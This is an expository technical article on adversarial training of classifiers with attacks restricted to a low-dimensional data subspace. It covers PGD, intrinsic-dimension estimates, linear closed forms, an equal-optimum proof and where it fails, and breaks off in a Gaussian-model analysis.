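# Adversarial training with perturbations restricted to a low-dimensional data subspace

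## Adversarial training and the restriction to a data subspace

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do not alter its answers. Ordinary training lowers the average error on the original examples, whereas adversarial training first replaces each example with the most damaging nearby version that an attacker could construct, and then lowers the error on those versions. It responds to the discovery, more than a decade ago, that a change to an image too faint for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate deep neural network misclassify it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

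The protection that adversarial training gives depends on which changes the attacker may make. Usually, the attacker may make any change below a certain size, in any direction. But real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and most directions in that space lead to arrays no camera would record. Training can therefore restrict the attacker to the directions in which the data vary. The question is how much protection this restricted training gives, and against which attacks.

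### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the standard formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Take an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers, its label $y$, a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ that grows as the classifier does worse. Let $S$ be the perturbation set, the collection of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may add to an input. The trainer then solves

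$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. The formulation is appealing because it defines success exactly. If the inner maximum is small enough at some input, no perturbation in $S$ fools the classifier there, though this implies nothing about perturbations outside $S$.

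In most work $S$ is a norm ball, the set of all $\delta$ whose size is at most a budget $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures size by the largest change to any single coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, they used the conventional $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 in one experiment and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 in another. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

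For a deep network no formula gives the worst $\delta$, so the attacker has to search. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the input or a random point near it, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a step that increases the loss, and moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the perturbation set. In the $\ell_\infty$ case the update is

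$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back. In the $\ell_2$ case the attacker typically steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total perturbation whenever it grows longer than $\varepsilon$. A single step of the $\ell_\infty$ version, with $\alpha = \varepsilon$, is an older attack called the fast gradient sign method.

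PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, since the loss is not concave in the input, but experiments support its use. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many distinct local maxima, far apart from each other, with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Training then updates $\theta$ on the perturbed inputs as if they were ordinary data. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10.

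Johnson and Rim (2026) explain in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that adversarial training takes roughly $K$ times as much computation as ordinary training, because each of the $K$ steps of PGD needs its own gradient. They still treat it as the standard against which researchers measure new defences, because it has withstood attacks designed specifically to break it, and most of its rivals have not.

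### How few directions image data use

The set $S$ in the min-max objective does not have to be a full ball. Mądry and colleagues chose the $\ell_\infty$ ball as an approximation of what looks the same to a person, and remarked that richer notions of similarity deserved study. One candidate is based on the shape of the data.

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the simplest description of that shape. It finds the direction along which a dataset varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data covariance, and the first few span the top eigenspace. If a few directions account for nearly all the variance, the data lie close to a low-dimensional linear subspace. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) applied PCA to the two standard image datasets in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer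 ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They found that 98 of 3,072 components account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 86 of 784 do so in MNIST.

However, a flat subspace can have more dimensions than are needed to describe the data. A circle in a plane spans two linear dimensions, but a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. Similarly, data on a curved surface, or data manifold, can span many linear dimensions even though the surface itself has few. Close to any one point, the surface looks like a flat tangent space, whose dimension is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe local variation. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated this dimension for the same datasets in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, using three methods. Local PCA applies PCA to small neighbourhoods. The other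 two use distances to near neighbours, based on the principle that in $q$ dimensions the number of points within radius $r$ grows like $r^q$.

| Measure | Source | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | | 784 | 3,072 |
| Components holding 90% of variance | Melamed and colleagues | 86 | 98 |
| Components holding 95% of variance | Melamed and colleagues | 153 | 216 |
| Intrinsic dimension, local PCA | Haldar and colleagues | 38 | 9 |
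| Intrinsic dimension, maximum likelihood | Haldar and colleagues | 13.36 | 27.66 |
| Intrinsic dimension, two nearest neighbours | Haldar and colleagues | 14.90 | 31.65 |

Larger images also have low intrinsic dimension. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, found intrinsic dimensions far below the pixel count in every image collection they measured. *MGPO* (2026), a paper on compressing training sets, gives their estimates for ImageNet as 26 to 43, while ImageNet photographs usually enter a network as 150,528 numbers.

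The individual estimates are less reliable than the general conclusion. Local PCA gives MNIST an intrinsic dimension about four times that of CIFAR-10, while both neighbour methods give CIFAR-10 the higher estimate. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the images of the digit 1 in MNIST. Seven gave estimates between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth gave 84.7, which is still a small fraction of the 784 input dimensions. Some of the errors are systematic. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, note that estimates from distances tend to be too low, estimates from the angles between neighbours tend to be too high, and short-range noise pushes estimates up towards the full input dimension.

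The data may also not lie on a single surface. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), reviewing the evidence in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, describe a version of the hypothesis in which each class of image has its own manifold, disconnected from the others and with its own dimension. Haldar and colleagues' maximum-likelihood estimates of dimension for separate CIFAR-10 classes do vary, from about 18 for one class to about 24 for another. Whoever restricts an attacker therefore has to decide whether to use one subspace for the whole dataset or one per class.

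### The restricted problem

Suppose the data lie in, or near, a subspace of dimension $q$, and let the columns of the $d \times q$ matrix $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Any perturbation then splits into two parts:

$$\delta = \underbrace{UU^\top \delta}_{\text{inside the subspace}} + \underbrace{(I - UU^\top)\,\delta}_{\text{at right angles to it}}.$$

The first is the on-manifold part, the second is the off-manifold part, and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $\delta$. Haldar and colleagues illustrate this with the simplest case, in which the data lie on line segments in a plane. An on-manifold perturbation moves a point along its segment, while an off-manifold perturbation moves it off the line, into a region where there is no training data and the classifier's decision boundary is only extrapolated.

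Unrestricted training lets the attacker use both parts. Subspace-restricted training allows only the first. With an $\ell_2$ budget the two objectives are

$$\text{unrestricted:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

$$\text{restricted:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+Uz, y)\Big].$$

The restricted attacker chooses only the $q$ numbers in $z$. Because $U$ preserves lengths, $Uz$ is as long as $z$, and the restricted perturbation set is a flat slice through the centre of the full ball. For any fixed classifier, the restricted attacker can therefore do at most as much damage as the unrestricted one. But a classifier that withstands every restricted perturbation may still be very vulnerable to unrestricted ones. Melamed et al. and Haldar et al. both prove, for two-layer networks, that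 ordinary training can leave a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations perpendicular to the data.

Xiao and colleagues use the $\ell_2$ norm here because it makes projection simple. PGD must return to the perturbation set after every step, which with an $\ell_2$ budget only requires shortening $z$ when it is too long. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the set is the intersection of a cube with a tilted plane, and finding the nearest point in it is a separate optimisation problem.

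On real images, the split is also less clean than in the algebra. A tenth of CIFAR-10's variance lies outside the first 98 components, so each photograph has an off-subspace part, which the restricted attacker leaves unchanged. Keeping 216 components instead would count as on-manifold some perturbations that the 98-component cutoff rules out. Directions with little variance can also matter for the label, so the discarded ones could include a faint detail that separates two classes.

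The restriction can be partial. The attack in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) keeps the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget but steers the search towards regions that the data support. Despite its similar name, *Subspace Adversarial Training* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) confines the updates of the model's parameters to a subspace and lets the perturbations lie anywhere in the norm ball.

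### Reasons for confining the attacker

Researchers most often justify the restriction on grounds of realism. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) compared unrestricted and on-manifold attacks on images of characters and clothing. Unrestricted perturbations looked like random noise. On-manifold perturbations, found with a generative model of the data, were recognisable edits such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. They also built a synthetic dataset of letters whose manifold they knew exactly, attacked it without restriction, and projected the results back onto the manifold. The projections were almost always the original images, so the attacks had moved the images almost entirely at right angles to the manifold. Someone training a model for inputs that might occur in practice could reasonably consider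 training against many of these perturbations wasted effort.

However, a large enough move along the data manifold can change the true label, for example by turning a 5 into a 6, and the classifier is then right to change its answer. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an on-manifold example as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution, and they approximate this condition by modelling each class separately. A linear subspace is also only a loose approximation of realistic data, since it contains many arrays that are not plausible images. Finally, the realism argument is weak when an attacker can write arbitrary values into the input file, because such an attacker does not care whether the result looks natural.

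Another motive for the restriction is to reduce computation, but searching over 98 numbers instead of 3,072 saves little by itself. To find the gradient with respect to $z$, the attacker computes the full input gradient and multiplies it by $U^\top$, so $K$ steps inside the subspace take about as much computation as $K$ steps outside it. The restriction saves computation only if the search needs fewer steps or the subspace makes a search unnecessary. Johnson and Rim's method avoids the search. It derives a few sensitive directions from the network's weights and activations and penalises the network's response along them, which takes computation equivalent to 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST, this matched 40-step training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the input's length but did worse for larger ones.

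Their subspace describes the network, not the data. It does capture directions that attacks use. When they removed the component of each perturbation lying in it, the attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the component in a random subspace of the same dimension lowered it only to 25.4%. This is good evidence that a low-dimensional search can suffice at small budgets, but it is no evidence that the top eigenspace of the data is the right place to search.

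A third hope is that restricting the perturbations will help clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, which unrestricted adversarial training tends to lower. If clean accuracy falls because the model learns to resist meaningless perturbations, leaving them out should reduce the drop. Stutz and colleagues go further and argue that misclassified on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, so training on such examples should improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Xiao and colleagues' results are mixed. On ImageNet, training against on-manifold perturbations gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, but on CIFAR-10 it gave slightly lower clean accuracy than even unrestricted adversarial training.

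In some settings, an attacker really can change only some of the features. In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different facts about the same people and train one model without pooling their records. A bank might hold account histories, an employer income records, and a credit bureau other indicators of risk. Being able to falsify the employer's records doesn't let an attacker change the bank's. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with an attack that changes only a designated set of features, each by at most $\varepsilon$. On a German credit dataset, with $\varepsilon = 0.20$, the attack flipped 9.3% of the decisions of the paper's own model and 21.7% of those of the most vulnerable alternative. The paper used the attack only to test models, but the same perturbation set could be used unchanged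 in the min-max objective.

This subspace is spanned by some of the coordinate axes, so even the $\ell_\infty$ projection is easy to compute, by setting the forbidden coordinates to zero and clipping the rest. Unlike a data subspace, it is determined by the attacker's access rather than the variance of the data, and the attacker cannot move at all in the directions it excludes. A top eigenspace excludes directions in which the data vary little, but an attacker with full access to the input can still use them.

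## The worst perturbation inside a linear subspace

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. The classifier, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x + b$ and predicts $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign. If the true label is $y$, the margin $m = y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is right. Common losses, such as the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, fall as the margin rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most.

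### The closed form

Adding $\delta = Uz$ to the input changes the margin by $y\,(U^\top w)^\top z$. The vector $U^\top w$ contains $q$ numbers, the weights as they act inside the subspace. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a $z$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon\|U^\top w\|_2$, and it does so only by pointing directly against $y\,U^\top w$. The worst restricted perturbation is therefore

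$$\delta^* = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\frac{UU^\top w}{\|U^\top w\|_2},$$

and the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation, here with $\phi$ for the loss as a function of the margin:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(y(w^\top x+b) - \varepsilon\|U^\top w\|_2\big)\Big].$$

The unrestricted attacker can move in the direction of $w$ itself, so it reduces each margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ instead. If $w$ is perpendicular to the subspace, $U^\top w$ is zero and the restricted attacker cannot reduce any margin.

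This formula is a special case of published results. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that in any norm the unrestricted attacker lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $w$, which is the largest value of $w^\top\delta$ when $\delta$ has norm at most 1. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) allows the budget to vary by direction, so the perturbation set is an ellipsoid with matrix $\Sigma$ and the margin falls by $\varepsilon\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. Setting $\Sigma = UU^\top$ gives the restricted formula. Their ellipsoid must have some thickness in every direction, so the subspace is the limit as the thickness outside it shrinks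 to zero.

The same algebra gives the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives it for an arbitrary subspace. With two classes, its length is $m/\|U^\top w\|_2$, compared with $m/\|w\|_2$ for an unrestricted attacker. With more classes, the difference between two classes' weight vectors replaces $w$, and the attacker picks the rival class that requires the shortest perturbation.

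### A worked example

Take $w = (3, 0, 4)$ and $b = 0$, and let the data lie in the plane of the first two axes, so the third coordinate of every input is zero. The input $(2/3, 0, 0)$ with label $+1$ has a margin of 2. Both attackers have an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

Inside the plane, the weights are $(3, 0)$, a vector of length 3. The restricted attacker adds $(-0.5, 0, 0)$, which lowers the margin by 1.5 to 0.5, so the prediction doesn't change. The full weight vector has length 5. The unrestricted attacker adds $(-0.3, 0, -0.4)$. This lowers the margin by 0.9 through the first coordinate and by 1.6 through the third, which is zero in all the data. The margin falls to $-0.5$, so the predicted label flips.

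Because that coordinate is always zero, the third weight has no effect on any clean prediction. The table shows what happens when it changes.

| Third weight | Clean margin | Margin after restricted attack | Margin after unrestricted attack | Smallest perturbation that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.5 | −18.1 | 0.05 |

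Testing only on clean data and restricted attacks would not distinguish these classifiers, even though the last is more than thirteen times as easy to fool as the first.

### Networks, to first order

A deep network has no single weight vector, but for a small enough perturbation its loss is nearly linear in the input. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top\delta .$$

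This is the linear problem again, except that the attacker now wants $g^\top\delta$ to be as large as possible. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, solve it for data on a smooth manifold. When the budget is small, they replace the part of the manifold near $x$ with its tangent space. The worst perturbation is then the gradient projected onto the tangent space and scaled to length $\varepsilon$:

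$$\delta^* \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{UU^\top g}{\|U^\top g\|_2}, \qquad \text{rise in loss} \approx \varepsilon\,\|U^\top g\|_2 .$$

On a flat subspace $U$ is the same for every input, but on a curved manifold it depends on the input. To this order of approximation, restricted training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the part of the loss gradient that lies along the data, while unrestricted training penalises the whole gradient. Shaham and colleagues used the formula to explain an older method, the manifold tangent classifier, which penalises changes in a network's output along tangent directions. Their experiments used ordinary norm balls, so they did not test the restricted version.

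The first-order approximation can misestimate the size of the effect even where it gets the direction right. In the example above, with the logistic loss, the restricted attack raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.474, an increase of 0.347. The first-order formula predicts an increase of 0.179, about half as much. The unrestricted attack raises the loss by 0.847, but the formula predicts 0.298. The classifier is linear, so all of this error comes from the curvature of the logistic loss.

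In a network the direction can be wrong too, since the gradient changes as the input moves. If the projected gradient is zero at $x$, the formula predicts no damage, although a larger step within the subspace may reach a region where the network is wrong. PGD accounts for the changing gradient by recomputing it after each step.

Curvature in the decision boundary makes the linear formula less accurate for the restricted attacker than for the unrestricted one. The unrestricted attacker takes the shortest route to the boundary, while the restricted attacker approaches at an angle $\theta$ and travels further, so the boundary can curve further from its linear approximation along the way. Fawzi and colleagues bound this effect for a boundary of constant curvature. If the shortest distance is $r$ and the boundary's radius of curvature is $R$, the linear estimate of the restricted attacker's distance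 is too short by a factor of at most $1 + 2.25\,(r/R)\tan^2\theta$, provided that $\tan^2\theta \le 0.2\,R/r$. In the worked example $\cos\theta = 3/5$, so the bound applies only if $R$ is at least nine times $r$. If only a tenth of the gradient's length lay in the subspace, $R$ would have to be about 500 times $r$. The linear formula is therefore least reliable when the subspace contains little of the gradient.

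Curvature of the data manifold adds a separate error. A tangent step of length $\varepsilon$ puts the perturbed input about $\varepsilon^2/(2R)$ off the manifold, where $R$ is the radius of curvature.

### Why the two problems have the same optimal value

If the data lie exactly in the subspace and the budget is in $\ell_2$, the trainer cannot achieve a lower worst-case loss against the restricted attacker than against the unrestricted one, even though the restricted attacker is weaker. The proof is elementary and comes from no particular paper. It turns any classifier that resists restricted attacks into one that resists unrestricted attacks equally well.

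Let $P = UU^\top$ be the matrix that projects an input onto the subspace. Given a classifier $f$, build a new one, $\tilde f(x) = f(Px)$, which projects its input first. On clean data the two agree, because $Px = x$. If an unrestricted attacker adds $\delta$, then

$$\tilde f(x+\delta) = f(Px + P\delta) = f(x + P\delta).$$

The perturbation $P\delta$ lies in the subspace, and it is within the budget because projection never increases a vector's $\ell_2$ norm. Every unrestricted attack on $\tilde f$ therefore has the same effect as some restricted attack on $f$. This means the unrestricted worst-case loss of $\tilde f$ is no higher than the restricted worst-case loss of $f$, so the best achievable unrestricted loss is no higher than the best achievable restricted loss. It is also no lower, since an unrestricted attacker can raise the loss of any fixed classifier at least as much as a restricted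 one can.

The argument requires the trainer to be able to choose $\tilde f$. A linear classifier only has to replace $w$ with $Pw$. If a network's first layer multiplies the input by an unconstrained matrix $W$, then $WP$ can replace $W$ without changing the architecture. A convolutional first layer usually cannot absorb $P$, because $P$ mixes distant pixels, so the network needs an extra layer for the projection.

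For linear classifiers with two classes the equality holds in every norm, though the proof has to change. Ribeiro and colleagues include a duality result for finding the smallest weight vector that fits given data. Substituting $U^\top$ for their data matrix and $U^\top w$ for their outputs gives

$$\max_{\|Uz\|\le\varepsilon} w^\top Uz \;=\; \varepsilon\,\min_{v\,:\;U^\top v \,=\, U^\top w}\|v\|_* ,$$

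where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The vectors $v$ on the right are all the weight vectors that act on the subspace exactly as $w$ does, so they differ from one another only in their off-subspace weights. The restricted attacker's best result against $w$ is what the unrestricted attacker would achieve if the trainer had chosen those weights as well as possible. An unrestricted trainer is free to choose them that way, at no cost in clean accuracy, and so reaches the same optimal value.

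Setting the off-subspace weights to zero is the best choice in $\ell_2$, but it may not be in $\ell_\infty$. Suppose that the data lie on the line spanned by $(2, 1)$, that $w = (2, 1)$, which has no off-subspace part, and that the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1. An attacker restricted to the line can move a point by at most $(1, 0.5)$ in either direction, which reduces the margin by 2.5. An unrestricted attacker can change both coordinates by 1 and reduce the margin by 3. The weights $(2.5, 0)$ give every point on the line the same score as $w$ does, but they limit the unrestricted attacker to a reduction of 2.5. They are more robust because they have an off-subspace part, $(0.5, -1)$.

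### Many solutions to the restricted problem

The two problems have the same optimal value but different sets of solutions. When the data lie in the subspace, both the score $w^\top x$ and the restricted attacker's effect depend on $w$ only through $U^\top w$, so the off-subspace weights do not affect the restricted objective. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in the span of their first 98 principal components, the weights along the other 2,974 directions could take any value without changing that objective.

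Nearly all of these settings are fragile. If $w_\perp$ is the off-subspace part of $w$, an unrestricted attacker needs a perturbation of length only

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\|U^\top w\|_2^2 + \|w_\perp\|_2^2}}$$

to flip the label. For any distance one would like to guarantee, only a bounded set of values of $w_\perp$ meets it, while the set of minimisers is unbounded. Which minimiser gradient descent reaches depends partly on where it starts.

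Tanay and Griffin described this geometry in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They tilt a flat decision boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary, which moves the boundary arbitrarily close to the data without changing accuracy. They measure vulnerability by the angle between $w$ and the line joining the two class means. If that line runs along the first axis in the worked example, the angle is 0° when the third weight is 0, 53° when it is 4, and 86° when it is 40.

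Any minimiser of the unrestricted $\ell_2$ objective must have $w_\perp = 0$, because the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ grows with $\|w_\perp\|_2$ while the clean margins stay fixed. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also removes boundary tilt along low-variance directions in deep networks. For linear classifiers and data exactly in a subspace, the conjecture follows from the penalty formula.

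Ribeiro and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression with more features than training examples. The training inputs then span a data subspace of their own, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. Unrestricted adversarial training selects the one of these vectors with the smallest dual norm whenever the budget is positive and no larger than a threshold they calculate. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, that vector lies in the span of the training inputs. In their simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero as the budget fell to the threshold.

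Like unrestricted attacks, adding even a small penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the restricted objective makes $w_\perp = 0$ the best choice for the free weights, because nonzero values would increase the penalty without reducing the loss. Restricted training with ordinary weight decay is therefore enough to give robustness in all directions if the data and model are exactly linear and the optimiser reaches the minimum.

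### Projecting the input before classifying it

The construction $f(Px)$ is also a practical defence, which researchers tried before they had this argument for it. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) reduced the dimension of inputs before classification. Attack success fell by about half, even for attackers who knew the defence, and the classifiers lost 0.5–2% in utility. The algebra predicts a partial effect because projection alone removes only the off-subspace part of an attack, so $f$ must still be robust inside the subspace.

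In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) project each colour channel of an image onto its top 200 principal components and adversarially train a network that takes the projection as input. The attack is not explicitly restricted to the subspace, but the network receives only $Px$, so the loss gradient with respect to the input always lies in the subspace. If PGD starts from the clean image, its perturbations therefore stay there too, and adding an explicit restriction would not change the training of a classifier of this form.

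The method also uses randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes the most common prediction. This gives a certificate, a distance within which the prediction provably (with high probability) does not change. More noise allows larger certificates but obscures the image. For the same variance in each direction, noise confined to $r$ of $n$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{r/n}$ times as long as noise in all $n$, so the method can use more noise in each remaining direction. Among networks with a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, those trained with this method kept about 65% clean accuracy, against about 50% for the earlier smoothing method. The earlier method did better at very small radii because the PCA step slightly reduces accuracy.

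The projection can also be learned, and it can act on a network's internal features instead of its input. *Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this in BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of features for a classifier. PCA on these vectors showed that clean features and the changes caused by attacks each occupied a low-dimensional subspace, with little overlap. The method therefore adds two linear layers, one that compresses the features to a few dimensions and one that expands them again. The whole system is trained on adversarial examples. One loss term keeps the reconstructed features close to the originals, and another pushes the retained and discarded parts towards statistical independence.

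One of their attacks, TextFooler, replaces important words with synonyms until the prediction changes. On film reviews from IMDB, the method kept 78.6% accuracy under this attack, compared with 17.8% for PGD training and 5.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, and its clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. Removing the projection layers lowered accuracy under attack to 34.7%, and removing the adversarial examples lowered it to 45.5%. On QQP, a dataset of paired questions, an earlier defence that prunes the network did better than the method, reaching 47.2% compared with 34.1%.

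The equal-optimum proof does not explain these gains. It assumes an orthogonal projection, which cannot lengthen a perturbation, but *Subspace Defense* uses two learned layers that can. The proof also bounds the perturbation in the space being projected, but changing a few words may shift BERT's features a long way, and the part of that shift inside the clean subspace passes through. The evidence for *Subspace Defense* is therefore empirical, and it covers attacks that substitute words or characters and query the model.

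### Where the equality fails

The proof assumed data exactly in the subspace, but a real image has a residual $x_\perp$ outside it, so the projected classifier sees

$$f(x + P\delta - x_\perp).$$

Removing the residual also perturbs $f$'s input, in a direction that the restricted attacker never tried. If the residual has length $\rho$, $f$ has to withstand a combined change of length up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\rho^2}$, part of it off the subspace. For CIFAR-10, 98 components leave out a tenth of the variance, so $\rho$ is typically about 0.3 times the image's distance from the mean image. Training $f$ on projected images avoids the mismatch but changes the problem, because neither $f$ nor the attacker can then use the residual.

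The residual does not necessarily rule out robustness. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier exists whenever each class is concentrated on its own region and the regions are far enough apart. In one of its examples, two classes fill thin slabs around two different planes through the origin. Under attack, the paper's classifier misclassifies at most a fraction $e^{-\alpha}/2 + 2\varepsilon$ of inputs, where $e^{-\alpha}$ is the thickness of the slabs, so thin slabs add very little error. However, a single projection would not help here, because the two planes together span the whole space and projecting onto their span removes nothing.

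On a curved manifold, the equality can fail even if every data point lies on the surface. Suppose two sheets with different labels run parallel at a distance of $1.5\varepsilon$. An attacker who must stay on the sheets cannot cross between them, so a classifier can be perfectly robust. An unrestricted attacker can move inputs from both sheets to the same point midway between them, where no classifier can classify both correctly. This cannot happen in a linear subspace, because the midpoint of two data points is also in the subspace and the restricted attacker can reach it too.

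With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection argument fails because projection can enlarge the largest coordinate. For example, projecting $(1, 1)$ onto the line through $(2, 1)$ gives $(1.2, 0.6)$. In $d$ dimensions, projection can enlarge it by a factor of up to $(1+\sqrt d)/2$, or about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image. Awasthi and colleagues have a related problem when they convert $\ell_2$ certificates into $\ell_\infty$ ones. They must divide the certified radius by a factor between $\sqrt r$ and $\sqrt n$ that depends on the projection. For $r = 200$ components of a channel with $n = 1{,}024$ pixels, the factor is between 14 and 32, so they look for projections that keep it near 14.

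For nonlinear models in $\ell_\infty$, the optimal values themselves can differ. An example constructed here has three equally likely inputs with different labels, $(4,-2,-2)$, $(-2,4,-2)$ and $(-2,-2,4)$. All lie in the plane where the coordinates sum to zero, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 3. An unrestricted attacker can move all three inputs to $(1,1,1)$, which is outside the plane. An attacker restricted to the plane can't move all three to the same point, but can do so for any two, such as the first two at $(1,1,-2)$. Against the restricted attacker, a flexible enough classifier can give each true label a probability of at least 1/2, so its lowest worst-case cross-entropy loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Against the unrestricted attacker, it has to split its probability among three labels at $(1,1,1)$, and the lowest loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. With only two classes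 and a fully flexible model, the midpoint argument restores the equality, but this isn't guaranteed for a network of limited size.

The projection may also discard a low-variance direction that the classifier needs. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024) illustrates this with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less but distinguishes the remaining cases. A projection that keeps only wing length protects the classifier from attacks on the beak feature, but makes some hummingbirds and insects impossible to tell apart, even without an attack.

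## Solving the whole min-max problem for Gaussian data

In the bird-and-insect example, the data vary little along the beak direction, but that direction still helps separate the classes. Gaussian data can contain such directions and are simple enough to give formulas for both the attacker's best perturbation and the trainer's best response to it.

### The two-class model

The model comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the inputs of class $y$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_*$ and covariance $\Sigma_*$. The trainer chooses a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ to describe the data. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives an input a low probability density:

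$$\ell(x; y\mu, \Sigma) = \tfrac12 \ln|\Sigma| + \tfrac12 (x-y\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-y\mu) + \text{constant}.$$

The quadratic term measures how far the input is from its class mean, in units of the model's standard deviation along each axis. The model assigns an input to the class under which the input is more likely, by taking the sign of $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. This is a linear classifier with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the weight is $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, so a direction gets a large weight if the class means differ along it and the data vary little.

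With enough data, ordinary training recovers $\mu_*$ and $\Sigma_*$. Multiplying every input by its label turns the two classes into a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_*$. Because the perturbation set is symmetric, this does not change the attacker's options, so $y$ is no longer needed.

Ilyas and colleagues solved the unrestricted problem. Xiao and colleagues restricted the attacker in two ways, in an analysis that Xiao and colleagues published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025. In eigenspace training, the attacker adds $U_q z$, where the columns of $U_q$ are the top $q$ eigenvectors of the covariance and $z$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. In latent-space training, the attacker perturbs the internal code of a generative model, which then produces the altered input. The generative model here is probabilistic PCA, which treats each input as

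$$x = Wz + \mu + \text{noise}, \qquad W = U_q(\Lambda_q - \sigma^2 I)^{1/2},$$

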